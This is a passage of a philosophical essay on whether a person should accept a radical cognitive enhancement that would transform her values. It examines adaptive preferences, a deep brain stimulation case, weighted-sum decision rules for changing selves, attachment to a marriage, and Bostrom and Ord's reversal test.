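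But Mara could be like the fox too. Until the clinic opened, she could have only a human mind, so it was convenient to be content with one. In a survey Bostrom discusses, only 27% of respondents said they would like to live to 100 or beyond. When a later question asked them to imagine that they could do so by dieting, exercising and avoiding tobacco, alcohol and stress, 64% said it would be worth it. Bostrom wonders whether people first gave the approved answer, that they had come to terms with death, and whether the second question felt more like a real choice. If he is right, people may say they do not want something mainly because they do not expect to get it. Mara's preferences could therefore be shaped by what is available to her both before and after enhancement.

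Philosophers of disability, including Elizabeth Barnes, reply that outsiders too readily discount satisfied people. Many able-bodied people say they would rather die than live with paraplegia, but, as Bostrom points out, most people who become paraplegic find their lives worth living. If an outsider attributes their satisfaction to adaptation because he already assumes their lives are bad, he cannot then use the adaptation to show that they are. The fox fits people born with a disability even less well, because they have no earlier life to talk themselves out of wanting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that they may be wary of the appeal that making people normal has in medicine.

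A defender of the procedure can use the same reply. If Mara dismisses the recipients' satisfaction merely because their divorces make her sad, she is making the outsider's mistake. But she has a separate reason for caution, because the procedure acts on the mind and seems to change what people value. The recipients would also have to show more than people with paraplegia do when they say their lives are worth living, because a life can be well worth living without being worth giving up another good life for.

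Someone can still improve her preferences by learning from a change in her circumstances. Imagine a violinist who injures her hand, takes up composing and comes to prefer it. She may have discovered that what she had always loved was working out how a piece fits together, and that performing got in the way. Or she may have stopped thinking about the violin because she could no longer play it. Suppose a surgeon then repairs her hand. If she drops composing within a week, she was probably just making the best of her injury. If she keeps composing, and can explain why without mentioning the injury, she has probably learned something about herself.

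Mara could look for similar evidence among the recipients. If one of them hurried home when her former husband offered to take her back, her contempt for marriage was probably sour grapes. If she refused, she might have learned something about marriage, or the procedure might have removed her interest in it. Mara would have to consider the recipient's explanation and, as with other cases of deference, see whether it contained anything Mara could recognise as a reason.

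Adaptive preferences can be sensible. The violinist is right to love composing while she cannot play, and it would be cruel to talk her out of it. Her preference is a good guide to living with an injured hand, but it gives a healthy violinist no reason to injure her own hand.

### The Dutch patient

Deep brain stimulation gives doctors a rare chance to ask the same person for his views in two states of mind. Surgeons implant electrodes in the brain and a stimulator in the chest, and a remote control turns the stimulation on or off and adjusts it, as *Losing Meaning* explains. Some patients describe the effect as "a second birth" and others say they no longer feel like themselves, according to *Is the Personal Identity Debate a “Threat” to Neurosurgical Patients?*, though many show no noticeable change of personality.

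*Manipulation of mental competence* (Leentjens et al., 2004) reports the case of a 62-year-old Dutch man with advanced Parkinson's disease. Three years after doctors implanted electrodes in his brain, he went into hospital because the stimulation had made him manic. He was behaving chaotically, had delusions of grandeur and had run up serious debts. A mood stabiliser did not help. When doctors adjusted the stimulation, his mood became normal and his judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. They could find no setting that relieved these symptoms without making him manic.

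The patient could live in a nursing home, bedridden but mentally well, or on a chronic psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and manage everyday tasks reasonably well. He chose the psychiatric ward while he was not being stimulated. After a thorough ethical evaluation, the doctors accepted his decision and had him legally committed there.

The doctors deferred to the patient's decision in the unstimulated state because he was competent to decide about his treatment in that state. They did not need to show that it was more natural or closer to his real self, which would have been difficult, since by then one state depended on a device and the other on a serious disease. His competence also did not oblige him to choose the option that would keep him competent.

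The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer has suggested that the patient may have felt more authentic when stimulated. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, objects that this is speculation without the patient's own testimony. He might have just wanted to get out of bed. In any case, he could choose to live in the manic state without trusting the opinions he formed in it. Mara could likewise accept the procedure for reasons she has now, such as wanting to solve a problem in her field, and give no weight to how pleased she would be afterwards.

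If the doctors had asked him only in his manic state, his approval would have been worth much less. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two other patients with Parkinson's disease who developed hypomania, a milder form of mania, without realising it. Their movement had improved dramatically and neither complained of side effects, but their families reported harmful behaviour. Doctors resolved the hypomania by adjusting the stimulation. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert (2017), in *Ethische overwegingen bij de behandeling van psychiatrische aandoeningen met diepe hersenstimulatie*, suggest that when stimulation changes a patient's values or habits, the ethically important question is whether the patient finds the change disruptive or liberating. That is a reasonable question, but these two patients would presumably have reported nothing wrong.

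Competence is less help in deciding Mara's case, because she would be competent both before and after the procedure. Enhanced Mara would be far more intelligent, but doctors do not normally let the more intelligent person decide. Leentjens, Horstkötter and de Wert say that a doctor must follow a competent patient's wishes even when they go against medical advice. By that standard, present Mara is entitled to make the choice, and enhanced Mara would be entitled to run her own life afterwards. Richter draws a similar conclusion about a patient whose personality changes after he receives an implant but who can still decide for himself. Removing the device would be too intrusive, even if he had asked beforehand for doctors to remove it if his personality changed.

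But someone can be entitled to choose without being a good judge of the options. The Dutch patient had an advantage that Mara lacks, because he had already lived in the manic state and his doctors could restore his judgement before asking him. While competent, he could weigh the debts and chaos of mania against being bedridden. He had experienced both conditions, although even he was not quite Mill's ideal judge, because he had to rely on memory for what mania was like.

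His choice was also less final than Mara's. The philosopher Walter Glannon, whom Richter quotes, finds it paradoxical that an autonomous decision could take away the patient's capacity to make later decisions about his treatment. The adjustable stimulator makes this less troubling, because doctors could in principle turn it down, wait for his judgement to return and ask him again. This would not pay off his debts, and, as Richter notes, the surgery is not easily reversible. Mara has to decide before she has any experience of the enhanced mind, and no one could restore her present mind afterwards to ask what she thought of it.

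## Choosing when the choice changes one's preferences

If neither standpoint is clearly better for judging the procedure, Mara could look for a rule that uses both. According to P1, any verdict comes from the earlier or the later standpoint, so a defensible rule that combined them would show that P1 is false.

Suppose Mara can put a utility on each life from each standpoint:

| | Staying as she is | Having the procedure |
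|---|---|---|
| By her present values | 60 | 40 |
| By her enhanced values | 10 | 90 |

These invented numbers leave aside her uncertainty about her later utilities. They also assume, for now, that both rows use the same scale.

### Both choices would look right afterwards

If Mara stays as she is, she will keep her present values and prefer her current life, which she rates at 60, to the enhanced life, which she rates at 40. If she has the procedure, she will prefer the enhanced life by 90 to 10. She will be content with her decision either way, so it doesn't help to ask which one she could stand by on reflection. People who visited the clinic but declined the procedure might, if surveyed, report as little regret as the 97 recipients do.

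Pettigrew (2018) explains in *Choosing for Changing Selves* that the philosophers Hare and Hedden call choices like this "self-reinforcing". His example of a "self-frustrating" choice is Cheragh's decision about whether to write a novel. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise above anything in the book, and she will wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't, her standards will stay where they are, and she will wish she had. A rule of choosing only what one would later approve of would allow Mara either of her options and Cheragh neither.

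### Choosing by one set of values

The simplest rule is to use present values, in which case Mara stays. This is appealing because only present Mara can make the decision. But Pettigrew describes Erik, who can pay an extra £50 into his pension now and get a free trip to a white-knuckle theme park when he is 90. Erik would love the trip today but probably won't at 90.

Keeping the £50 can still be the right choice by Erik's present values, for the same reason that Mara should not buy a season ticket for music that will soon bore her. But this protects the older Erik only as long as the younger one cares about him. If the younger Erik despised old people, the rule would let him ignore his older self completely.

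Mara could instead use the values she will have later, but those depend on what she chooses. If she stays, she will have the values in the first row, which favour staying, and if she has the procedure, those in the second, which favour the procedure. To get an answer, she has to judge each life by the values she would have while living it. She then compares 60 with 90 and accepts the procedure.

### The life one actually leads

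The philosopher Krister Bykvist defends an approach of this kind in *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006). He asks what is prudent, meaning best for the person choosing, when her actions will shape her preferences. He imagines someone who will prefer being single if he marries, and prefer being married if he stays single. According to Bykvist, a person's feelings about a life count only if he has them while leading that life.

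Suppose the man in the marriage case would value married life at 70 and single life at 80 if he married, but married life at 50 and single life at 40 if he stayed single. He would envy his single friends throughout the marriage, but on this view he should still marry, because he would value the married life he led at 70 and the single life he led at only 40. In *Can unstable preferences provide a stable standard of well-being?*, Bykvist accepts that a life can be better for someone even if they would not rank it higher while leading it.

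The approach also shows why Mara's expected gladness is a poor guide. Pettigrew imagines a reader who gets so caught up in books that she is always glad to have read the one she chose. A bleak book would leave her miserable and a frothy one cheerful, so if she has no preference beforehand, she should read the frothy one. On this approach, the relevant comparison is between 90 and 60, but a recipient who says she is glad is comparing 90 with 10.

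Without any restriction, however, the rule favors becoming easy to please. If a drug would make Mara value life in a cupboard at 95, then under the rule she should take the drug and live in a cupboard. Anyone who wants to avoid this result has to say which later values should count. The rule also covers only what is good for Mara, so she could accept it and still think she owes it to Jonas to refuse.

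### Requiring both standpoints to agree

A more cautious rule would require approval from both standpoints. Neither of Mara's options passes, because staying ranks higher in the first row and the procedure ranks higher in the second. If she then leaves things as they are, she will stay. But neither option would pass for a recipient who could have the procedure reversed, and leaving things as they are would mean staying enhanced, so the rule would favour whichever life a person already had.

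Agreement between Mara's present and enhanced values is still useful where it exists. Suppose a second clinic offers the same procedure but causes permanent headaches, which lowers its utility to 30 by her present values and 80 by her enhanced ones. The first clinic is better by both sets of values, so she can rule out the second without deciding which set to trust.

### Pettigrew's weighted sum

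Pettigrew wrote his book after more than a decade of trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He treats a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for all of them. The present self can rely on its own beliefs, since every self wants to get the facts right. But the other selves could fairly complain if it used only its own values, so Pettigrew takes a weighted average of all the selves' utilities.

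He defends averaging by arguing that a compromise should not be further from people's views than it needs to be. If one self values the enhanced life at 40 and another values it at 90, a compromise of 100 is needlessly far from both, because 90 is closer to each. He argues that only a weighted average avoids this problem in general.

When a person knows what each option would lead to, the value of an option is:

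V = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Each U is the utility one of her selves gives to the life the option leads to, and the weights w add up to 1. If she is unsure what an option would lead to, she calculates the weighted sum for each possibility and takes the expected value.

One of his examples has the same structure as Mara's choice. Aneri can become a police officer or a conservation officer. She now values police work at 3 and conservation at 5, but if she joins the police, she will come to value conformity more and value police work at 10. If she chooses conservation, her values will not change. She should join the police if her later self gets more than two-sevenths of the total weight.

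For Mara, let w be the weight of her self after the procedure. Her other selves share the remaining weight and have her present values. The two options are then worth:

Procedure: 40(1 − w) + 90w = 40 + 50w

Staying: 60

The procedure is worth more to Mara than staying as she is if w is greater than 0.4. At a weight of 0.3 it is worth 55, so she should stay. At 0.5 it is worth 65, so she should accept. The 0.4 cutoff matches the general threshold in Pettigrew, which for Mara is (60 − 40) ÷ (90 − 40).

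### Judging a life one never leads

This calculation does not use the number 10 in the table. Mara might think instead that both selves should judge both lives. Staying is then worth 60(1 − w) + 10w, or 60 − 50w, and the procedure is worth more if w is greater than 0.2. At a weight of 0.3, she should stay under the first version, by 60 to 55, but accept under the second, by 55 to 45.

Only the first version is Pettigrew's. Like Bykvist, he leaves out what a self would think of a life she does not lead. To show that this can be sensible, Pettigrew imagines a diner choosing between two menus. One begins with a pill that makes her love lemon sorbet and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and ends with the sorbet. The other begins with a pill that makes her hate both, though the ice cream slightly less, and ends with the ice cream. Whichever menu she picks, she will prefer ice cream to sorbet.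 But she should obviously choose the menu with the sorbet, because she will love it. If we counted what each possible diner thinks of both desserts, the ice cream would rank higher however we weighted the two diners, and she would eat something she hated.

The second version also makes it hard to decide whose opinions to exclude. If Mara stays, the enhanced woman who would have valued her life at 10 never exists. If that woman's opinion counts anyway, so should the opinion of the older, unenhanced Mara who will never exist if Mara accepts. Giving each of them half of the later weight would put the threshold back at 0.4, but only because of the particular numbers used here. Mara could also become a nun or a professional gambler, and it is hard to see why the opinions she would then have of the procedure should affect her decision.

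### Setting the weight

Pettigrew finds few rational constraints on the weights, and thinks that those he does find are closer to moral requirements. He does not require people to weight all their selves equally, because this could alienate them from their own decisions. Equal weights would give Mara's present self, for example, very little influence over her choice. If she expects to live for 40 years after the procedure and gives each of those years the same weight as the present one, her later self gets 40/41 of the total, or about 98%. If she also includes 20 past years in which she had her present values, her later self still gets about 66%.

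Giving equal weight to a person's past, present and future selves also leads to conclusions that Pettigrew finds intolerable. In his example, a person who lives in an oppressive society can campaign for modest reforms or learn to like things as they are. Suppose she values the society at 10 now and would value a slightly reformed one at 20, but would value the unreformed one at 60 once she had learned to like it. With equal weights, learning to like oppression is worth (10 + 10 + 60) ÷ 3, or about 27, and reform is worth 20.

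He suggests giving more weight to selves more closely connected to the present self, including those who share more of its relevant values. This discourages people from selling out, but it has an awkward consequence for Mara. Suppose she gives her later self a weight of 0.3, so the procedure is worth 55 and she declines it. Then the clinic offers an improved version, which enhanced Mara would value at 140 instead of 90. At the same weight it would be worth 70, and she should accept. But this later self's values are further from her own. If doubling the gap between 40 and 90 halves the weight, to 0.15, the improved procedure is still worth only 55, and no further improvement would change her decision if the weight kept falling in this way.

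Pettigrew welcomes a similar effect in the case of Fernando, who wants to commit part of his pension to charity but knows that his retired self will want to keep it for his children. The retired Fernando should not get his way just by wanting the money more intensely. That is reasonable for Fernando, but enhanced Mara might value her life at 140 because it is wonderful, and it would be strange to give her opinion less weight for that reason.

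The weighted sum uses both standpoints, so P1 is false as stated. But someone has to set the weight. Present Mara might choose 0.3 and stay, while enhanced Mara might say it should have been 0.9. Averaging the two gives 0.6, and Mara accepts, but this treats their opinions about the weight as equally important, which is another decision about weights. Pettigrew lets the present self set the weight, so she still decides from the earlier standpoint how much the later one counts.

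### Putting both rows on one scale

The calculation also needs a common scale. Philosophers and economists often measure utilities by the gambles a person would accept. If Mara assigns 0 to her worst outcome and 100 to her best, staying is worth 60 to her if she would be equally willing to stay for certain or take a gamble with a 60% chance of the best outcome and a 40% chance of the worst. Enhanced Mara could measure her utilities in the same way, but nothing so far ensures that the two scales match.

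Pettigrew objects to setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and everyone's best at 100, because people could then lower the value of their lives just by imagining better ones. Enhanced Mara would presumably be very good at imagining better lives, and each one she thought of would become her new 100. Her actual life would then score lower even though nothing in it had got worse.

Another idea is to look for things that matter equally to both selves, such as having coffee instead of tea. But even if coffee makes the same difference to Mara's day before and after the procedure, this only sets a common unit for the two selves, without showing where zero lies on each self's scale. Similarly, knowing the size of a degree does not show where a thermometer's scale begins.

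Moving the zero point of enhanced Mara's utility scale can change the advice. Adding 30 to both of her utilities gives 40 for staying and 120 for the procedure. She still prefers the procedure by 80, but the threshold in Pettigrew's version falls from 0.4 to 0.25. Subtracting 30 instead lowers her utility for the procedure to 60, and no weight then makes it the better choice. The version in which both selves judge both lives keeps its threshold of 0.2 in both cases, because the change affects both options equally. Pettigrew's rule ignores what people think of lives they do not lead, so it needs a common zero as well as a common unit, as he acknowledges.

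Pettigrew proposes to find both by comparing differences. Mara now gives her current life a utility of 60 and the enhanced life 40, a difference of 20. Suppose a recipient who once had the same utilities says that her opinion of the enhanced life has risen by two and a half times that difference, to 90, and that her opinion of her old life has fallen by the same amount, to 10. Those two comparisons would put the rows of the table on one scale. Pettigrew thinks people can reasonably make such comparisons, since they don't have to measure the absolute strength of a desire. But the recipient would have to remember how large the original difference seemed, and the colostomy studies give some reason to doubt that she could. L. A. Paul also doubts that such comparisons are reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, evidence about how people with disabilities judge their own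 welfare suggests that such comparisons are difficult to make.

### Other objections to averaging

Paul's other objection is that the weighted sum treats a person's future selves as third parties. Mara does not normally think of herself next Tuesday as a colleague whose interests she has to balance against her own. The objection is convincing for Mara's self next Tuesday, but less so for a future self who may no longer care about the things Mara cares about most. Treating that future self partly as another person may be accurate.

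The result of the weighted sum can also depend on how a person describes the outcomes. Pettigrew illustrates the underlying problem with two friends, Maura and Noni, who are deciding whether to see a film called *Washington* without knowing whether it is a biography of the president or a political drama. Maura would value the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and is 75% confident that it is the biography. Noni's values and confidence are the other way round. Going to the cinema therefore has an expected utility of 1 for each of them, and staying at home has a utility of 0. Averaging their utilities for "seeing *Washington*" gives 1, so they should go. But averaging their utilities for each kind of film gives −1 in both cases, so they should stay at home.

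The same thing can happen with one person's selves. Pettigrew proposes describing the outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the person's selves will care about. That is a reasonable requirement for someone choosing between police work and conservation work, but Mara would have to list everything that matters to a mind far beyond her own. If P2 is even partly right, she may not know what to list.

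### Big decisions

Some philosophers think calculation is the wrong way to make a choice like Mara's. In *Opting*, a summary from 1984–85, Ullmann-Margalit argues that the prevailing theory of decisions works mainly for medium-sized ones, and that very small and very big decisions need separate treatment. She uses "opting" for big decisions that transform the person who makes them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, her later paper *Big Decisions* (2006) describes such decisions as "core-affecting" and irrevocable, and holds that they are not subject to rationality in the usual way.

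Mara's procedure fits this description closely. If Ullmann-Margalit is right, there may be no correct weight for Mara to discover, and neither accepting nor refusing would be irrational. A threshold of 0.4 would then make her choice look more exact than it is.

This seems plausible for the numbers in Mara's table, where the two rows rank the options differently, but not for every big decision. Suppose a woman is thinking of leaving a miserable marriage. Staying is worth 20 and leaving 50 by her present values, and staying is worth 10 and leaving 90 by the values she would have after leaving. Leaving would transform her and might be irrevocable, but it scores higher than staying in both versions of the weighted sum, whatever the weight. Big decisions are beyond calculation only when the answer depends on a weight or a scale that the person has no good way to choose.

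### Changing gradually

Ullmann-Margalit contrasts opting with conversion and with drifting. A person who drifts into a new life may never face a big decision. Mara, for example, might take a demanding job, spend more evenings with her colleagues and discover ten years later that she and Jonas have little to say to each other. She would still have the problem of changing values, but she would have had no single occasion to think about it.

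People can also change their values gradually and on purpose. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness and thinks joking is a waste of time, but would like to care a little more about frivolity. His friend Gail seems to have the balance right, so he considers spending more time with her in the hope of becoming more like her. His view about what sort of person he would like to be gives him a reason to try, even though the plan looks pointless when judged only by how much he now values frivolity.

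The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this kind of effort "aspiration". An aspiring person works towards a value that she does not yet fully grasp, and gradually comes to understand it better. She can therefore start without assigning a complete utility to the life she is aiming at. For example, someone might take up classical music because she suspects there is more to it than she can hear. Her reason for going to concerts may be vague at first, but much better by the fiftieth.

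Mara could aspire to a more intellectual life by spending several years studying mathematics with some of the recipients. She would learn what they found worthwhile while she still cared about her marriage, and she could stop if the marriage began to suffer. Jonas would have time to object, or to take up mathematics himself. The clinic's procedure would give her new values overnight, so she would have no chance to learn from the change as it happened and decide whether to continue.

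But even a sudden procedure could be part of a longer effort. If Mara had been working on a problem in number theory for 20 years, and had reached the limit of what an ordinary mind could do, she might go to the clinic for the same reason she had once gone to university. Her history would explain why she wanted to understand more mathematics, but if the procedure also made her stop caring about Jonas, it would not explain why she should, because she had never been trying to change how she felt about him.

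## How much present attachments should count

Mara may not need a rule for combining her two standpoints if her marriage already gives her enough reason to refuse. She could admit that the enhanced life might be better, by an amount she can't estimate, and still say that she loves Jonas and does not want to stop. If that is a good reason, it settles her choice even though P2 is true. Agar defends a view of this kind.

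### Agar's argument

As Davies presents it, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Radical cognitive enhancement would change a person's values so much that she would stop caring about some of the particular things she cares about now.
2. She should judge this change by the values she has now, even if she would have reason to be glad of it afterwards.
3. By her present values, ceasing to care about those things is a serious loss, and gaining better things to care about does not cancel it.
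4. So she has a strong reason to refuse.

The first premise is a prediction, and the recipients' divorces give Mara some evidence for it. Davies considers a comparison with dementia, which changes a marriage profoundly but often leaves it valuable. He doubts the comparison is much comfort. A person with dementia may need a carer and may not notice the gap between the partners, whereas an enhanced wife would need nothing from her husband and would notice the gap. People would also prevent dementia if they could.

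Agar uses the pod people to support the second premise. He does not think being a pod person is objectively bad, and he denies that human values can be ranked against theirs from a neutral standpoint. So when he calls joining them a mistake, he must be judging by human values.

This example is easier than Mara's, because pod people have lost their emotions and enhanced Mara would presumably keep hers. It shows that later gladness is not enough to justify a change, but not that present values should always take priority. Growing up is a counterexample. At ten, Johnny might have hated the idea of losing interest in model aeroplanes, but Agar agrees that a child would be unwise to take a "Peter Pan" pill that kept his values childish for ever. Agar's explanation is that growing up leads to a long period in which people's values are fairly stable and they can make lasting plans. Mara already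 has that stability, and the procedure would disrupt it. The explanation is reasonable, but a ten-year-old can hardly appreciate the benefit of stability, so Agar is not judging the child's choice only by the child's values.

### The statue and Job's children

The third premise resembles what the philosopher G. A. Cohen called "conservative bias". On this view, Davies explains, people have a reason not to destroy a beautiful statue even if they could use the material to make a more beautiful one. They should cherish a valuable thing for its own character and history, as well as for how much value it has. Cohen did not think this reason was absolute, and he expected people to disagree about how much better a replacement would have to be.

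The biblical story of Job illustrates the difference between things that can be replaced and things that cannot. Job loses his livestock and his ten children. God later gives him twice as many animals as he had before, including 14,000 sheep in place of 7,000, and ten more children. The new sheep seem to be adequate compensation for the old ones. The new children may make Job happy, but they do not make up for the ones he lost, and twenty would not have either.

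Most of what is terrible in the story happens to the children, who die, whereas Jonas would only lose his wife. A closer case would be a father who is offered ten new children, whom he would love just as much, in exchange for his present ten, who would live happily with another family. He would not miss the children he gave up. Most fathers would refuse, and the promise that they would not miss their children would probably make the offer worse.

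Davies thinks people hold a conservative bias most firmly in close relationships. Someone who would drop a friend after meeting a wittier and kinder person has perhaps not understood friendship. Mara might find the companionship that marriage offers more easily with another recipient, but she is committed to finding it with Jonas.

### Human values and personal ones

Agar ties his argument to what he calls species-relative values, which human beings properly hold but members of another species might not. Blackford doubts that this adds much. The values that all human societies share seem to be quite general ones, such as security, love for one's children and some sympathy for other people. They do not obviously include a wish to remain human, and they might even include impatience with human limits, which would support some radical enhancements.

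Davies thinks the argument works better with personal values, because a loss matters according to how important the thing is to the person who would lose it. Someone who has always found her emotions a torment and wants to be rid of them might not lose much by joining the pod people. With this change, whether someone should refuse depends on what she values. An unmarried recipient with few friends may have shared all of Mara's human values and still had little reason to refuse. Mara only has to explain to the clinic's doctors what Jonas means to her, without defending human nature.

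Davies also distinguishes indirect from direct changes in attitude, either of which can damage a relationship. In his example, Petra wants to hunt Sumatran tigers. If she gives up the idea because it is illegal, the change is indirect, and she can still wish that it were legal. If she gives it up because she comes to see that killing animals for fun is cruel, the change is direct, and she has nothing left to wish for. If the procedure gave Mara work that kept her away from home, the change would be indirect, because she would still love Jonas and want to find time for him. If it made her see their marriage as trivial, the change would be direct, and she would have no wish to repair the damage.

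Davies thinks the conservative bias counts against direct changes but not indirect ones. Mara should therefore ask the recipients how their marriages ended. She should worry much less about becoming like a woman who moved abroad for her research and misses her husband than like one who cannot remember why she ever cared about him.

### A reason that a large benefit could outweigh

On Davies's reading, present attachments give a person some reason to refuse enhancement, but a large enough benefit could outweigh that reason. He also objects to Agar that only a very powerful enhancement would threaten Mara's marriage, and such an enhancement may bring benefits large enough to outweigh that threat.

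This makes P2 relevant again. If a large enough benefit could outweigh Mara's reason to stay, she apparently has to know how large the benefit would be, and according to P2, she cannot know this. Her attachment to Jonas therefore settles the question only if she can act on it without weighing it against everything the enhanced life might contain.

To some extent, people do act on their attachments in this way. A happily married man does not usually estimate the gains from joining a dating site before deciding not to, because he is not looking for another wife. It would likewise be odd to call Mara irrational for refusing to give up her marriage for benefits whose appeal she cannot see. But she can already see the appeal of some benefits. If the procedure would probably enable her to cure a disease that kills thousands of children, she would have to weigh that against her marriage.

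The conservative bias can also favour enhancement. Davies cites Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu, who point out that some enhancements respect existing value and others may be needed to preserve it. If Jonas had already had the procedure, for example, Mara might want it for the sake of the marriage.

### Are her present values the right ones?

Even if Mara should judge by her present values, those values may not be good for her. Stoner argues that Margaret, the office worker who remakes herself with insect genes, has this problem. She becomes the boss, as she wanted, but the role does not suit her, and succeeding at it makes her less likely to discover something that would. Stoner thinks most people resemble her in both respects, so a radical enhancement in pursuit of their present values is probably a mistake for them too.

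Someone who thinks her values have settled may be wrong. Stoner cites Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013), who found that people in youth, middle age and old age all thought they had changed a lot but expected few further changes. Psychologists call this the "end of history illusion". Stoner says that at sixteen he would gladly have had his eyesight and strength improved, and his curiosity about everything except football dulled. He gave up football before he was eighteen and is relieved that nobody offered him those changes.

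Stoner has in mind enhancements that help people get what they already want. Mara's procedure might instead replace her values, so it is less clear that she risks being stuck with poor ones. Stoner's argument may even count against Agar's. If Mara's present values probably do not suit her very well, and will change over the next ten years anyway, it is harder to see why she should give up so much to protect them.

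However, the survey result is about how much people expect to change, and it does not show that they change for the better. It also gives Mara no reason to think she would be better off without her marriage. If anything, Stoner's argument is a reason for her to wait, because the procedure cannot be undone and she can presumably return to the clinic if her values develop over the next ten years and she comes to want it.

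Blackford raises a different problem for the view that present values favour staying as we are. He finds it plausible that people can only choose by their present desires and values, since enhancement would change the standards by which they later judged it. But those values usually include some openness to change, even to change in the values themselves. People have children, join the army or go to medical school knowing that they will come to care about different things. Present values would automatically rule out such changes only if they included a wish never to change, which few people have.

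Blackford makes a similar point about societies. If people in the past had foreseen how far their descendants would relax sexual taboos, they might have prevented the change, and many people are now glad they did not. Mara at nineteen might similarly have forbidden herself to marry.

So Mara could accept the procedure by her present values if she is adventurous enough. Blackford compares radical enhancement to a young American's trip to Europe to "find herself", which has no definite aim, though enhancement is much riskier. But a person can be open to change and still want particular things to stay the same. The traveller may be ready to come home with new politics and a new religion, and still be horrified at the thought of no longer loving her sister. Blackford himself assumes that everyone values keeping their present social bonds, and says that enhancement should at least not undermine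 the empathy those bonds depend on.

### The reversal test

People also cling to what they have for bad reasons. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the existing situation. In one study it cites, researchers asked Californian electricity customers to choose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with a reliable supply, 60.2% preferred to keep the combination they had, and only 5.7% chose the cheaper, less reliable supply that other customers had. Of those other customers, 58.3% preferred to keep theirs, and only 5.8% chose the first group's more reliable supply.

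Bostrom and Ord suspect that the same bias lies behind much of the opposition to cognitive enhancement. To detect it, they propose a test:

1. Take a proposal to change something that varies by degrees, such as intelligence, which people think would have bad consequences overall.
2. Ask whether a change in the opposite direction would also be bad.
3. If it would, ask the people who oppose both changes to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side.
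4. If they cannot explain it, suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord reason that intelligence could have many possible levels, and only a few can be better than the levels just above and below them. It would be a remarkable coincidence if humans were already at one of those few. Bostrom and Ord are mainly concerned with the consequences of enhancing a whole population, and they leave moral constraints aside, but they say the test also applies to an individual's choice about her own good.

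Mara would certainly refuse a safe procedure that made her less intelligent, so she has to explain why she does not want to be more intelligent either. If she says that clever people are no happier, or that she might get bored, the test makes her answer awkward, because she does not want to become less intelligent to be happier or less easily bored.

Bostrom and Ord consider four general ways to answer the test, and think that all of them fail for the cognitive enhancement of a population:

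- **Evolution.** Natural selection may already have found the best level, as it probably has for the size of the heart relative to the body. But people no longer live as their distant ancestors did, and evolution never aimed at their happiness.
- **Transition costs.** The move may cost more than it is worth, which might be why the United States should keep its old units of measurement. But the costs of enhancement would occur once, and the benefits would last.
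- **Risk.** The results may be terrible. They may also be wonderful in ways nobody can foresee, as human music and literature would have been to an australopithecine.
- **Effects on existing people.** A very large enhancement might turn someone into a different person, which could be bad for the person she was. But children change enormously as they grow up, and nobody thinks this is bad for them.

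Mara has a better answer, because she does not have to claim that her intelligence is ideal for a human being. It is roughly the same as Jonas's. If she became much more or much less intelligent, they would no longer be equals, so her present level may well be better for the marriage than the levels on either side. Bostrom and Ord describe a similar exception in a note about social equality. When someone's welfare is average, raising or lowering it makes society less equal.

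Bostrom and Ord's answer about transition costs also fits Mara's case badly. A school can rewrite its curriculum once and then benefit from having cleverer pupils. Mara's marriage would also end only once, but she would lose all the years she would otherwise have had with Jonas. Finally, they say that the test is less conclusive when the proposed change is very large. It would be a coincidence if the best level of intelligence were exactly the present one, but much less of a coincidence if it lay between Mara's present level and the level the clinic offers.

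### The double reversal test

Bostrom and Ord have a second test, which is supposed to take account of costs and risks automatically:

1. Suppose that people think both raising and lowering a quantity would be bad.
2. Imagine that some natural cause is about to lower it, and ask whether it would be good to intervene to keep it where it is.
3. If so, imagine that the natural cause later disappears, so that the earlier intervention will now raise the quantity above its old level. Ask whether it would be good to undo the intervention.
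4. If not, there is a strong case for making the first intervention even without the natural cause.

In their example, a poison gets into the water supply and causes mild brain damage. A permanent gene therapy exactly offsets the damage. Years later, the poison starts to disappear, and everyone is about to become more intelligent than people were before the poisoning. Nobody would suggest putting more poison in the water to prevent this. If it is good to let people become more intelligent, it should have been good to enhance them in the first place.

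In Mara's version, she has an illness that would slowly destroy her mind, but a permanent treatment keeps her intelligence where it is, and she stays happily married. Then the illness goes away. The treatment will now make her as intelligent as the clinic's recipients, with the same effect on what she cares about, unless she takes a harmless pill that would keep her as she is.

If she would not take the pill, she has to explain why she would let her marriage go when that took no effort but not when she had to make an appointment. She might reply that choosing to leave Jonas is worse than drifting away from him without deciding to. Bostrom and Ord grant that the difference between acting and allowing could matter morally, but the effect on the marriage would be the same.

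But Mara might well take the pill, and that seems far less absurd than poisoning the water. The poison in the original example offsets only a small improvement, which everyone receives together, so it creates no gap between spouses. Mara's improvement is enormous, and Jonas does not share it. The double reversal test is good at exposing people who would change their minds as soon as the default changed, but it gives no reason to doubt someone who would protect her marriage whatever the default.

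### Bias or attachment

This suggests a way for Mara to check whether status quo bias explains her reluctance to visit the clinic. Suppose everyone in her town will have the procedure on Monday unless they return a form. If she wouldn't bother to return it, her reluctance was probably status quo bias. The bias doesn't explain her refusal if she would walk through the snow to deliver the form because she wants to stay with Jonas.

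Mara would probably have been just as devoted to another man if she had married him instead, but that does not by itself make her attachment to Jonas a status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord define the bias as an error in which someone judges an option to be better because it is the existing one. Mara can be devoted to Jonas without believing that he is better than the men she did not marry, just as parents can be devoted to their daughter without believing that she is better than other children.

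Bostrom and Ord come close to conceding this. In a well-known experiment, researchers gave students either a decorated mug or a large chocolate bar at random, then offered them a swap. About 90% kept what they had. Bostrom and Ord say that the students may have grown fond of their mugs, and that this need not be irrational. They set such feelings aside because they are asking what would be good for everyone, and an answer to that should not just report one person's likings. Mara is asking what she herself should do, so her own attachments are relevant.

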